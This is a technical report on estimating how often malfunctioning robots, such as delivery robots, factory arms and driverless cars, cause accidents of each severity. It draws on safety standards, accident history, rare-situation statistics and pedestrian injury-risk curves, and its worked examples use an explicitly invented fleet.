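# Estimating the likelihood of small and large accidents from malfunctioning robots

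## What is to be estimated

A robot is a programmed machine that moves itself or other things with some independence from a human operator. Robots weld car bodies, carry shelves through warehouses, deliver parcels, assist surgeons and drive passengers through cities. Occasionally one malfunctions and hurts somebody, and the harm ranges from a bump to a death. Engineers, insurers and regulators want to predict how often accidents of each severity will occur. They express this as a rate, the number of accidents of a given severity per million hours of operation.

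That rate depends on the situations a robot works in as well as on the robot. Factories traditionally put dangerous robots behind fences, where little happens that engineers did not plan. In *Robot Accident Investigation*, Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020) forecast more accidents per machine among robots that work in homes, hospitals and streets, because people are unpredictable, their surroundings keep changing and most users have no training. They did not measure this difference, and they note that accident data are scarce, but their reasoning is persuasive.

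The vocabulary standard ISO 8373 (ISO, 2021) defines a robot as a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy" that moves about, handles objects or positions them. Autonomy here means only that the machine can do its task from its own sensing, without human intervention. The definition covers factory arms, warehouse vehicles, humanoids and driverless cars, but not manipulators that a person steers from a distance, which ISO classifies as "robotic devices". Surgical machines are a borderline case, since surgeons guide many of them, but the estimates should include them because their motors and software can malfunction in the same ways.

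These machines do not feel or want anything, which makes the estimate much simpler. A burglar who finds the door locked tries the window, so the frequency of burglaries changes in response to locks. A worn brake does not respond to precautions, and under fixed conditions its failure rate stays stable long enough to measure. Engineers do speak loosely of a robot's "goal", but they mean a quantity that its software minimises, such as journey time. If that software sends a robot through a group of schoolchildren to save four seconds, the cause is a formula that left the children out, and the quantity to estimate is how often robots using that formula will encounter children.

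### Malfunction, misuse and correct operation

A malfunction is any behaviour of a robot that its makers did not intend. The two best-known early deaths involving robots show how hard it can be to tell whether a malfunction killed someone.

Robert Williams, 25, worked at a Ford casting plant in Michigan, where one-ton automated carts with mechanical arms fetched castings from high storage racks. In January 1979 he climbed into the third level of the racks, and a cart struck and killed him. Judge Sullivan wrote in a later Michigan appeal ruling that Williams had gone in to investigate a malfunction in the storage system. According to the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th*, the robot was working too slowly and he was fetching a part himself; his family claimed that it had no warning noise. Neither account describes the cart that hit him as moving in a way its makers had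 not intended.

Kenji Urada, a 37-year-old maintenance worker at a Kawasaki plant in Akashi, Japan, died on 4 July 1981 while checking a malfunctioning robot. He had jumped over a safety barrier instead of opening it, which would have cut the power. He then apparently started the robot by accident, and it pinned him against a neighbouring machine. His colleagues did not know how to stop it.

Both men had entered the machine's space to deal with a problem. Some fatal accidents involve no malfunction. NIOSH's *Preventing the Injury of Workers by Robots* (1984), a bulletin from the American institute for research on workplace safety, describes a die-casting operator who got past a safety rail while the robot was running, presumably to clear scrap metal from the floor. The back end of the robot pinned him against a steel pole. The bulletin mentions no malfunction, and by its account the robot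 was operating normally.

An estimate of accidents from malfunction should leave out the die-casting death and, on balance, include deaths like those of Williams and Urada. Neither man would have been there without the malfunction, and a robot that often needs human intervention puts people in danger each time, even if it moves normally during the intervention. This category is not marginal, since only about a fifth of the severe robot accidents in a Finnish study cited by Winfield and colleagues happened during undisturbed automatic running.

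For misuse, the estimator can use the same boundary as ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles that includes misuse the makers could reasonably foresee and excludes cyberattacks and deliberate abuse (ISO, 2022). A child sitting on a delivery robot is foreseeable, so it counts as one more situation that the robot will meet. A saboteur has an aim, so estimating sabotage raises the same problem as estimating burglary.

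### Faults and design insufficiencies

A malfunction can come from a fault or a design insufficiency. A fault is a broken part or a programming error that makes the robot depart from its specification. Courthouse News reported on a lawsuit over the death of Wanda Holbrook, a factory worker, which alleged that a safety system or device had failed and that a robot then entered a neighbouring section of the line where it should never have gone. If the allegation is right, that was a fault. A design insufficiency means that the robot works as built, but its design cannot handle the situation it is in. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025), which describes how BMW assessed its first car that lets the driver look away from the road, gives potholes as an example. If nobody wrote a requirement that the car should slow down for bad surfaces, it can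 hit a pothole at full speed even though every component works.

The car industry has separate standards for faults and insufficiencies. ISO 26262 covers faults. It assumes that the specified behaviour is safe and addresses departures from it. ISO 21448 covers insufficiencies, including sensors that cannot perceive the surroundings correctly and decision software that behaves unexpectedly. ISO 26262 uses "malfunctioning behaviour" only for faults, whereas this report uses "malfunction" for both.

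The division is disputed. ISO concedes that an insufficiency could be read as a kind of systematic fault, but defends the division because the remedies differ. Werling and colleagues reply that much of the development work is the same, and that keeping two frameworks consistent takes effort. They also doubt that a standard based on repairing every error found can work for sensing at all. If a car must detect every pedestrian within 50 metres and locate each one to within a metre, testing will always find another miss, because no present system does so every time. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) points out a more basic problem, which is that ISO 21448 bases several of its definitions on "hazardous behaviour", a term neither standard defines.

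Werling and colleagues seem to be right for the purpose of estimating an accident rate. A pedestrian who is run over is equally hurt whether the cause is a snapped brake line or a camera that cannot cope with low sun, so both belong in one total. The distinction still affects how one estimates the rate, because many faults accumulate with hours of use, almost wherever the robot is, while an insufficiency appears only in situations that trigger it.

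Whether an insufficiency in a robot's design counts as a malfunction depends on where its makers meant it to work. In the die-casting death, the design could be called insufficient because the robot had no working sensor to detect a man behind its arm, and NIOSH recommended adding such sensors as a backup. But the robot operated correctly if its makers had ruled people out of that space, and malfunctioned only if people were meant to be there. People are always meant to be on a public pavement, so the same movement there would be a malfunction.

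### The rate as a sum over situations

A hypothetical company runs 1,000 delivery robots on city pavements. Each robot weighs 60 kg and has a top speed of 2 metres per second. Each operates for 2,000 hours a year, or 2 million robot-hours across the fleet. Each robot encounters people 10 times an hour, which makes 20 million encounters a year.

Exposure is the amount of operation over which one counts accidents, measured here in robot-hours. Miles or encounters would also work, provided the analyst says which. The accident rate is the number of accidents of a stated severity per unit of exposure. Severity is how much harm an accident does, on a scale from contact without injury to several deaths. ISO 26262 counts only injury and damage to health as harm, which would exclude contact without injury, but such contact is worth recording because it happens far more often than serious accidents.

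The rate then follows from three quantities for each type of situation:

λ(s) = Σᵢ rᵢ × mᵢ × hᵢ(s)

λ(s) is the rate of accidents of severity s per robot-hour. For situation type i, rᵢ is how often the type occurs per robot-hour, mᵢ is the chance that the robot malfunctions in it, and hᵢ(s) is the chance that such a malfunction causes harm of severity s. To get λ(s), one multiplies these three quantities for each situation type and adds up the results.

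Suppose the invented fleet's robots have two types of encounter with people. In 999 of every 1,000 encounters, the person walks past in plain view, and in the other one the person steps out of a doorway directly in front of the robot.

| Invented figures | Walks past in view | Steps out of a doorway |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters per year | 19.98 million | 20,000 |
| Chance of malfunction | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 |
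| Malfunctions per year | about 200 | 200 |
| Chance that a malfunction puts someone in hospital | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Hospital injuries per year | about 0.2 | 2 |

The total is 2.2 hospital injuries a year, or 1.1 per million robot-hours, and the doorways account for 2 of the 2.2. A trial on a wide promenade without doorways would have covered 99.9% of the encounters but missed nearly all of the danger. An estimate therefore has to begin from the operating conditions, meaning the places, weather, speeds, people and tasks the robot is approved for.

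The harm term also needs a separate value for each situation. Gleirscher (2019), in *Risk Structures*, gives the example of a car airbag. An airbag that goes off without cause shocks the occupant and, if the occupant is driving, distracts them too. Failure to go off causes harm only in a crash.

Road-vehicle researchers use much the same formula. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) multiplies the chance of a crash by its consequences and by the frequency of the scenario, then integrates over every scenario in the approved conditions instead of summing, because speeds and distances vary continuously. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) proposes finding the frequencies by tagging recorded drives with events such as "braking" or "lane change" and counting how often a given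 combination occurs per hour. This literature often uses "exposure" for the frequency of a situation, the rᵢ above, and not for the total amount of operation.

### The frequency–severity curve

The formula gives one rate for each severity, and the full estimate is the set of these rates. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) defines risk as a set of triplets, each made up of a scenario, its likelihood and its consequence. TU Delft's university textbook chapter *Probabilistic Risk Analysis* graphs such a set by ordering the scenarios by severity and adding up their probabilities from the worst down. Using rates instead of probabilities gives a frequency–severity curve, which shows how often accidents of at least a given severity occur.

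For the invented fleet, suppose that the same calculation for the other severities, with a few rarer situations added (a robot stalls on a tram track, say), yields these figures:

| Severity | Accidents per year at this level | Accidents per year at least this bad |
|---|---|---|
| Several deaths | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| One death | 0.02 | 0.021 |
| Injury that needs a hospital | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Minor injury | 30 | 32 |
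| Contact without injury | 150 | 182 |

If the last column is plotted against severity, the curve starts at 182 and can only fall as severity increases, because every fatal accident is also at least as bad as a bruise. The vertical axis has to be logarithmic, with equal steps for each factor of ten, or the curve beyond minor injuries would lie flat along the bottom.

The curve distinguishes frequent small accidents from rare large ones, which a single figure for average harm does not. The average is handier, and engineers often compute it by multiplying each consequence by its probability and adding the results. But a fleet that bruises people every week could have the same average as one that kills ten people once in a generation, and few cities would regard the two as equivalent. The curve is also useful for setting limits. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving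 Systems* (2020) asks regulators for a maximum rate of events at or above each severity level, which can be drawn as a ceiling on the same graph.

The two ends of the curve need different methods. At the left-hand end, the invented company can count events. It has about 15 contacts a month, and would notice within the season if that number doubled. It expects one fatal accident in about 48 years, so the chance of a decade without one is 81%. If the robots were five times as deadly as the table supposes, that chance would still be 35%, so ten years without a death would be weak evidence that the table is right. Overlooking a type of situation also distorts the estimate most at the far right of the curve, since the sum includes only the types that were listed.

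The rates of large accidents must therefore be inferred from events that happen often enough to count. *Risk Management Core* (2023) shows the simplest version of this with another imaginary fleet. It assumes that 1,000 automated vans in Berlin each have three near misses with pedestrians at crosswalks a year, and that one near miss in 3,000 is in fact a fatal collision. The result is one death a year. A company could check the figure of 3,000 near misses a year against its records within months. The ratio of one in 3,000 is much harder to check, yet the result depends on it, and the paper states that it does not attempt to give a valid figure.

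A robot's chance of failure can also be estimated from the chances that its parts fail. Werling and colleagues imagine a car with a camera, a lidar (a laser scanner) and a radar, which brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of the three detect one. In 1,000 test encounters, the camera never misses the pedestrian, the lidar misses once and the radar twice. After an allowance for the small sample, the estimated chances of a miss are 1, 2 and 3 in 1,002. The car fails to brake only when at least two sensors miss the pedestrian at once, and if the misses are independent, the chance of that is about 1.1 in 100,000. To support the same figure by testing the whole car, engineers would need around 100,000 encounters without a failure to brake, a hundred times as much data.

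The calculated chance of failure is accurate only if the sensors fail independently. If heavy rain blinded two of them at once in one encounter in 10,000, the true chance would be at least nine times the calculated one, and a sample of 1,000 encounters would probably not include such a case.

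## Describe the situations the robot can meet

The operating conditions determine which types of situation the sum includes. For example, it includes heavy rain only if the robots go out in it.

### Writing down the operating conditions

Makers of driverless cars have the most practice at writing these conditions down, and call them the operational design domain. DGITM's *ODD description elements* (2022), a French government document, traces the usual definition to one that the US Department of Transportation wrote in 2016. The 2016 definition ends its list of conditions with "other" constraints. Koopman and Fratrik (2019), in *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events?*, report from their work on autonomous vehicles that these "other" constraints make a long list that is hard to draw up without experience. Their own list, which they expect to be incomplete, includes glare,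 icing, the grip of the surface, local customs for giving way, and out-of-date maps. They also want the maker to state which rare things the robot must handle, such as a police stop, and which lie outside its conditions.

An estimator can use a condition only if somebody can measure it, so "good visibility" is too vague. In its guidance, the University of York divides the environment into parts such as temperature, wind and precipitation, but warns that so much detail is not always appropriate. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) describes one way to choose the conditions for a self-parking car. It lists what the car must be able to do and which conditions affect each ability. Detecting an obstacle depends on rain, fog, snow, light and the angle of the sun, while braking depends on whether the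 ground is wet or covered in snow. It then divides each condition into bands. Rain is light below 0.25 cm an hour and heavy from 0.77 cm an hour, and fog has five bands based on how far one can see.

Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance also used a program to redraw the limits from simulated drives, with mixed results. For some combinations of light, fog and rain, one of their printed rules places speeds above 44 km/h outside the operating conditions, while another places speeds above 57 km/h inside them. The rules conflict above 57 km/h, and an engineer would have to decide which is right. The field has few settled procedures for this work, as *Navigating the landscape of operational design domains* (2025), a survey of the research, found.

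For the invented delivery fleet, the description might include pavements at least 1.5 metres wide, street lighting or daylight, rain below 0.77 cm an hour and speeds up to 2 metres per second. It might exclude snow, street markets and festivals.

### Measuring how often each situation occurs

The frequencies come from recordings of operation under those conditions. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* uses 63 hours of recordings from 20 drivers on a prescribed 50 km route. The recordings contain 1,300 cases in which the car in front slowed down (20.6 per hour), 297 in which another car cut in (4.7 per hour), and 291 in which the driver came up behind a slower vehicle (4.6 per hour).

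Chance alone could put the figure for cut-ins off by about 11% in either direction, which is tolerable. The choice of route and weather could cause a much larger error. The drivers kept to one route, in daylight and good weather, so the rates may be different in the rain, after dark or in another town.

The formula for the accident rate multiplies how often the robot meets each situation by its chance of malfunction, so an error in either carries over to the result. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues, 2020) gives an illustrative example. If a road has fewer than 0.01 stationary obstacles per kilometre, and the car fails to brake in time for fewer than one in 1,000 of them, it will have fewer than one collision per 100,000 km. Each limit could be wrong, and the chances of error add up, so if each holds with 97.5% confidence,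 their product holds with at least 95%. A company that moves to a road with more obstacles can measure their frequency again and keep the braking figure, but only if the new obstacles are no harder to detect.

The invented company surveys 200,000 encounters, 1% of a year's total. If somebody steps out of a doorway in one encounter in 1,000, the survey will contain about 200 such encounters, enough to estimate their frequency to within about 14%. A situation that occurs once in a million encounters will probably be missing from the survey, although the fleet will meet it 20 times a year.

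### How combinations multiply

A situation is a combination of features, such as the light, the surface and the people nearby. The number of possible combinations is the product of the number of values each feature can take. The table compares three robots, using invented counts.

| Number of values (invented) | Fenced factory arm | Warehouse vehicle | Delivery robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 1 | 2 | 5 |
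| Ground | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Weather | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Load | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Who is nearby | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| What they are doing | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| What blocks the view | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Combinations | 6 | 768 | 216,000 |

An engineer could examine all six of the arm's situations in a morning. The delivery robot has the same seven features but 216,000 combinations, 36,000 times as many. Adding one more feature with five values, such as how crowded the pavement is, would bring the total to 1.08 million. The bands that Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance chose for light, rain, fog, snow and speed in a car park already give 1,350 combinations, without counting the people who might walk there.

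Some combinations cannot occur, and in many others the extra features make no difference. In *A Dependency-based Combinatorial Approach for Reducing Effort for Scenario-based Safety Analysis*, Madala, Do and Avalos-Gonzalez use such dependencies to reduce the work of analysing the safety of driverless cars. But discarding a combination merely because it seems unlikely is risky. Koopman and Fratrik point out that in a large fleet, unlikely events often happen to some vehicle. They want the maker either to show that the vehicle handles a combination or to explicitly exclude it from the operating conditions.

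Research on ordinary software suggests that testers may not need to try every combination of factors. In the early 2000s, Richard Kuhn and colleagues at the American standards institute NIST examined failures in medical devices, a web browser, a web server and a NASA database, and counted how many factors had to coincide to trigger each one. One or two factors were enough for between 70% and 97% of the failures, depending on the system, and none needed more than six. A single test covers many pairs of values at once, so testers can cover every pair without running every combination. The delivery robot has 216,000 combinations, but covering every pair takes at least 100 tests and covering every triple at least 600.

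This result may not apply as well to robots that learn to recognise things from examples. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, describes a person with a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, a driverless car should stop and then drive on when the way is clear, but if the person is a construction worker holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign round. The person, the pole and the sign are all ordinary, but the right behaviour depends on how they are connected. Engineers may not have listed that connection as a feature, and testing all pairs finds interactions only among the listed features.

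### Why rare situations matter together

A type of situation that occurs once in a million encounters is usually negligible on its own, but the combined frequency of such types depends on how many there are.

Suppose there are a million types of situation and the frequency of each is proportional to 1 divided by its rank, so the second most common type occurs half as often as the most common and the tenth occurs a tenth as often. A robot that has mastered the 1,000 most common types will meet a type it hasn't mastered in 48% of its encounters. Mastering the 100,000 most common types lowers this to 16%, even though none of the remaining 900,000 types occurs more than once in 1.4 million encounters.

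This result depends heavily on the shape of the tail, the part of the distribution that contains the rare types. If a type's frequency is proportional to 1 divided by the square of its rank, frequency falls much faster as rank increases.

| Types mastered | Encounters outside them, 1/rank | Encounters outside them, 1/rank² |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 48% | 0.06% |
| 10,000 | 32% | 0.006% |
| 100,000 | 16% | 0.0005% |

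Every tenfold increase in mastered types removes another 16 percentage points in the middle column and about nine tenths of what remained in the right-hand column.

Philip Koopman, who has worked on the safety of driverless cars for about 30 years, argues that the real world resembles the middle column. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), he warned that a heavy tail of surprises could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety by driving, waiting for failures and fixing them one at a time, because each fix removes one rare type and too many others remain. He concluded that a vehicle also has to detect when it faces something unfamiliar. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, he doubts that training will solve the problem in the foreseeable future. He sees the industry's reliance on remote staff, who help when a robotaxi's software is uncertain, as an admission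 that training has not solved it.

The argument is valid if the tail is heavy, but Koopman does not measure the tail. He defines an edge case, the industry's term for a rare or unusual situation, as anything that the training data under-represent. He adds that when a driverless car makes a mistake without an equipment defect, it has "by definition" met one. Edge cases therefore cause every mistake that is not due to an equipment defect, whether or not the tail is heavy, so a list of such mistakes cannot show that it is. The accident record of Waymo's driverless taxis across several American cities is a better test.

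In *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, a 2024 comment in *Nature Communications*, Liu and Feng argue that the difficulty is that dangerous events are rare and each depends on a very large number of variables. They consider the shape of the tail inessential. They support this with a result about deep learning, in which a program adjusts its parameters step by step, estimating the direction of each step from a batch of examples. If only one example in a million is dangerous and the rest contain no information about danger, the variance of that estimate is at least a million times what it would be if the program ignored the ordinary examples. The proof needs simplifying assumptions, which Liu and Feng say hold best early in training. The result also implies that learning gets harder as a vehicle gets safer, because a safer vehicle produces fewer dangerous examples to learn from.

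Both positions are partly right. Learning from raw recordings is slow in both columns of the table because the situations are rare. But the shape of the tail determines how much safety a company gains from each further year of finding and fixing failures, and Koopman's pessimism about that process is justified only if the tail is heavy.

### Estimating the share of unseen situations

It may seem impossible to estimate how often a robot will meet something that nobody has recorded. The statistician I. J. Good published a method in 1953, crediting the idea to Alan Turing:

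chance that the next encounter is of an unseen type ≈ n₁ / N

N is the number of encounters recorded so far, and n₁ is the number of types that occur exactly once among them.

If type i makes up a share pᵢ of all encounters, the chance that it occurs exactly once in N encounters is N × pᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)^(N−1). The chance that it first occurs in the Nth encounter is pᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)^(N−1). Summed over all types, the first expression gives the expected number of types seen exactly once, and the second gives the chance that the Nth encounter is of a new type. The chance of a new type therefore equals the expected number of types seen once, divided by N. The analyst does not need to know how many types exist or what shape the tail has.

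Suppose 40 types of encounter occur exactly once in the invented company's survey of 200,000 encounters. The chance that another encounter falls outside the recorded types is then about 40 in 200,000, or 1 in 5,000. Over 20 million encounters a year, that makes about 4,000 encounters with types the survey missed, though fewer than 4,000 such types, since some will turn up repeatedly. With only 40 single sightings, the estimate could be off by a third or more by chance.

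How much these 4,000 encounters matter depends on how often the robots malfunction in them and how serious the harm is. If the robots malfunction in one encounter in 20, and one malfunction in 100 puts somebody in hospital, as at the doorways, the missing types of situation would add two hospital injuries a year. That would nearly double the earlier table's total of 2.2.

Engineers can also test Koopman's assumption by counting the types seen only once. If there are a million types with frequencies proportional to 1/rank, a survey of 200,000 encounters should contain about 52,000 such types. If the frequencies are proportional to 1/rank², it should contain about 310. The invented fleet found 40, which would rule out the heavy tail for its own pavements, at least given how its engineers divided encounters into types. A company with real recordings could do the same calculation in an afternoon.

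The estimate depends heavily, however, on how the engineers divide encounters into types. If they use only two types, "person walks past" and "person steps out", both occur hundreds or thousands of times, so n₁ is zero and the estimated chance of something new is zero. If they record everybody's exact speed, height and clothing, all 200,000 encounters are unique and the estimated chance is 100%. Neither figure is useful. The types should be fine enough that the robot is about equally likely to malfunction anywhere within one of them, but engineers often learn which differences matter only after a failure. Koopman's team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training had included neither rain nor construction zones. Few people would have thought to list clothing colour as a feature. It is sensible to repeat the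 estimate with a coarser and a finer set of types and report all the results.

The formula also assumes that encounters are independent and that conditions stay the same. A street festival can produce 50 encounters of an unusual type in one hour, so the formula does not count that type as seen only once, even though all 50 came from a single event. Counting such a cluster as one encounter corrects for this. Changes over time are harder to correct for. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, Koopman (2025) warns that every software update and every change in the surroundings may invalidate earlier experience. After an update, the robot may no longer handle a type of encounter it had mastered, such as people stepping out of doorways, even though the update does not change how often that type occurs.

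### Deciding which collisions are reasonably foreseeable

A manufacturer cannot prepare for every situation, so regulators have to say which ones it is responsible for. A 2021 United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping forbids the system to cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable", but it doesn't define either term numerically. De Gelder and Op den Camp propose numbers for this purpose.

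They call a scenario reasonably foreseeable if it lies within a range chosen so that cases outside the range occur no more often than a threshold ε, which they state per hour of driving:

cases per hour × share of cases outside the range = ε

Cars in front slowed down 20.6 times an hour in their recordings. If ε is 0.1 per hour, or one case outside the range every ten hours, the range has to include 99.5% of cases. To find that range, they need a distribution of how hard the cars braked, which they estimate in two ways. One method places a small bell curve on every recorded case and adds the curves up. The other uses only the most extreme tenth of the cases and fits them with a curve from the statistical theory of extremes.

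| Limit of the foreseeable range | One case outside in 10 hours | One case outside in 100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Braking of the car in front, bell curves | 3.0 m/s² | 5.4 m/s² |
| Braking of the car in front, extremes only | 2.3 m/s² | 3.4 m/s² |
| Speed of a car cutting in, as a share of one's own, bell curves | 70% | 10% |
| Speed of a car cutting in, as a share of one's own, extremes only | 81% | 42% |

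The methods disagree, much more so at the stricter threshold. Part of the gap arises because the bell-curve method fits several quantities at once, so many different ranges satisfy the equation. There is also too little data. By De Gelder and Op den Camp's rule of thumb, a threshold of ε requires about 1/ε hours of recordings, so a threshold of one case in 100 hours requires about 100 hours, and they had 63.

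A single case counts as "preventable" if a simulated skilled and attentive driver avoids the crash at least half the time. This driver has an average reaction time of 0.92 seconds and brakes that can slow the car by at most 6 m/s². If the car in front brakes at 5 m/s² until it has lost 85% of its speed, for example, the crash is preventable when the cars start at 20 m/s (72 km/h) but not when they start at 30 m/s (108 km/h). In 10,000 simulated runs of each scenario, the driver crashed 9 times when the car in front slowed down, 24 times when a car cut in and never when approaching a slower vehicle.

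These results are useful for comparing scenarios, but they are far too high as absolute rates. Multiplying the simulated crash probabilities, as refined by a second round of simulation, by the recorded frequencies gives about one crash every 39 hours of driving, which is far more often than attentive drivers crash. The driver model or the fitted distributions must be much too pessimistic. De Gelder and Op den Camp say that the results depend strongly on the driver model and that its realism needs evidence.

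A more serious difficulty is that the threshold can exclude the encounters that cause most injuries. The invented delivery robots meet somebody stepping out of a doorway 20,000 times in 2 million robot-hours, or 0.01 times an hour. With a threshold of one case in 100 hours, the company could leave all these encounters outside the foreseeable range, although they cause 2 of its 2.2 hospital injuries a year. De Gelder and Op den Camp chose their thresholds for illustration and accept that large-scale use may need a much lower one. For this fleet to meet only one case a year outside the range, the threshold ε would have to be 0.0000005 per hour. By their rule of thumb, measuring a rate that low takes 2 million hours of recordings, which is as many hours as the whole fleet operates in a year.

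### How a wider range changes severity

Fraunhofer IESE's *ODD Change Management* describes how companies often start with narrow operating conditions and widen them later to reach more customers. Widening adds types of situation to the sum, and accidents in the new situations can be more harmful. Higher speed, for example, leaves less time to react and makes a collision more violent. Koopman and Fratrik's list includes children and people who are injured, impaired or drunk, who may be unable to follow the rules that other pedestrians follow. It also includes street dining, parades and festivals, where many people are within reach of one malfunctioning robot.

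Suppose the invented company drops its ban on using robots at festivals, adding 20,000 encounters a year in dense crowds. The robots malfunction in one encounter in 100, as at the doorways, but a malfunction in a crowd puts somebody in hospital one time in 25 instead of one in 100. The festivals then cause 8 hospital injuries a year on top of the existing 2.2. A 0.1% increase in encounters has more than quadrupled the number of hospital injuries.

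However, a robot that has experienced more variety may malfunction less often everywhere, including in its old surroundings. The perception system that overlooked people in yellow would presumably have done better on dry days too if its training had included rain. Liu and Feng note that people learn to drive in under 100 hours because they can reason about what they have not seen. They see promise in large models trained on broad text and image data, though these models still produce false output. They offer this as a research direction, not an experimental result.

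More experience does not always help, either. Koopman cites a March 2026 *Wired* article about a school district that tried and failed to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. He suspects the cause is the use of systems that learn the whole task of driving at once, because engineers struggle to work out which examples will correct a recurring error in them.

In the invented fleet, wider experience would have to cut malfunctions by nearly four fifths in every type of situation just to bring hospital injuries back down from 10.2 to 2.2. Attending festivals seems unlikely to help that much. The company could instead train its robots on recordings of crowds and keep them away from festivals, which would give them whatever robustness the variety provides without the added exposure.

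## Estimate how badly one malfunction can hurt

For most accidents between one robot and one person, the harm term hᵢ(s) in the formula for the accident rate is the product of two chances:

hᵢ(s) = chance of contact × chance of severity s, given contact

The chance of contact depends on how far away the person is, how fast the robot is moving, and whether the person notices in time and has room to step aside. The severity of any injury depends on the robot's moving mass and speed, the area and shape of the surface that touches the person, and which part of the body it touches. It also depends on whether the robot pins the person against something and whether the person falls.

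The invented fleet's 200 doorway malfunctions a year put two people in hospital. If half of those malfunctions end in contact, the company is assuming that one contact in 50 leads to a hospital injury. It can check that assumption against crash data and laboratory tests.

### Choose a severity scale

The five levels used so far are convenient for an accident log, but "injury that needs a hospital" covers everything from a broken wrist to a coma. Crash researchers use the Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS), which grades each injury from 1 (minor) to 6 (currently untreatable). A person's overall grade, called MAIS, is the grade of their worst injury. It is worth splitting the hospital level in two to match:

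| Level | AIS grade | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contact without injury | None | Robot brushes a coat |
| Minor injury | 1 | Bruise |
| Moderate injury | 2 | Simple fracture, concussion |
| Serious injury | 3 or higher | Broken bone that protrudes from the skin |
| One death | Recorded separately | |
| Several deaths | Recorded separately | |

Deaths need their own levels because AIS grades injuries, not their outcomes, and a frail person can die of an injury that a younger one would survive. American police use a coarser scale, KABCO, which runs from K for killed to O for no injury. Researchers must convert it to compare police records with medical ones.

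The choice of scale can change an estimate more than any other decision at this stage. IIHS's *Vehicle height compounds dangers of speed for pedestrians* (2024), from an American road-safety institute, gives these chances of injury for a pedestrian hit by the front of a car, SUV or pickup:

| Impact speed | Moderate or worse | Serious or worse | Fatal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 mph | 46% | 18% | 1% |
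| 35 mph | 86% | 67% | 19% |

Out of 100 collisions at 20 mph, an analyst would count 46 accidents if an accident means at least a moderate injury, but one if it means a death. The apparent effect of speed also depends on this definition. Going from 20 to 35 mph roughly doubles the number of people with at least a moderate injury, but it multiplies deaths by 19.

### Calculate the energy

A moving robot's kinetic energy is half its mass times the square of its speed, so doubling the mass doubles the energy and doubling the speed quadruples it. The invented delivery robot, at 60 kg and 2 m/s, has 120 joules. A 2,000 kg car at 30 mph (13.4 m/s) has about 180,000 joules, or 1,500 times as much.

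Most of the car's energy never reaches the pedestrian, because the car keeps moving after the impact. If both bodies are free to move, the most energy that can go into deforming them is

½ × (m₁ × m₂) / (m₁ + m₂) × v²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and v is the speed at which they approach each other. For an 80 kg adult standing still, this comes to about 69 joules from the robot and 6,900 from the car, so the ratio drops from 1,500 to 100.

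The formula also shows why extra weight matters little once the robot is much heavier than the person. A 15 kg child hit at 2 m/s faces at most 24 joules from the 60 kg robot, and at most 30 from a robot of unlimited mass. Paez-Granados and Billard (2022), in *Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children*, simulated robots hitting a child's head and found that the robot's mass had little effect above 20 kg.

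Two common circumstances make the impact worse. If the child walks towards the robot at 1.1 m/s, the approach speed rises to 3.1 m/s, which increases the energy by a factor of 2.4. If the child is standing against a wall, the robot cannot push them away, so the impact can involve up to the full 120 joules instead of 24.

The severity of an injury depends on more than energy. A sharp corner concentrates the same force on a much smaller area than a padded bumper. A robot arm that closes at one centimetre per second has almost no kinetic energy, yet it can crush a hand because its motors keep pushing. This is how a robot could pin Kenji Urada against a neighbouring machine. A light push can cause a bad fall, and a robot carrying acid or molten metal can injure someone by spilling it.

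Some robots can injure people without touching them. In *Probabilistic modelling and safety assurance of an agriculture robot providing light-treatment*, Adam, Ye and colleagues (2025) analysed a farm robot that treats strawberry plants with ultraviolet light, which harms human eyes. They assumed that anyone who came within 3 metres during treatment would be injured. The harm from such a robot depends on distance and exposure time, so the analyst has to estimate the chance that someone comes too close instead of the chance of contact.

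### Turn impact speed into a chance of injury

An injury-risk function gives the probability of an injury of at least a stated severity at each impact speed. Researchers fit one to collisions for which they know both the speed and the injuries. Monfort and Mueller (2024), in *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States*, used 202 American crashes, and their curves are the source of the percentages in the IIHS table. For a pedestrian and vehicle with the sample's average characteristics, their formula for a serious or fatal injury simplifies to

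P = 1 / (1 + e^(4.35 − 0.091v))

where v is the impact speed in km/h. The probability is 10% at 24 km/h (15 mph) and about 50% at 48 km/h (30 mph).

The risk to a particular person can differ greatly from the average. Monfort and Mueller's formula includes age, and at 24 km/h it estimates a 10% chance of serious injury for a 42-year-old and 21% for a 72-year-old. The height of the vehicle's front edge also matters, because a high one hits the torso or head instead of the legs. At 35 mph, the chance of serious injury is 52% with a car of median height and 91% with a pickup of median height, whose front edge is 33 cm higher.

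This formula would be unreliable at a delivery robot's speed. At zero speed, it gives a 1.3% chance of serious injury, and the matching formula for moderate injury gives 5%, although touching a stationary car rarely injures anyone. A curve of this shape never reaches zero. Monfort and Mueller included only impacts at 5 km/h or more, and they excluded pedestrians under 16. Their data contained too many severe crashes, so they reweighted it to match police-reported crashes nationwide. But people often do not call the police after a harmless bump, so the curve probably still overstates the risk at low speeds.

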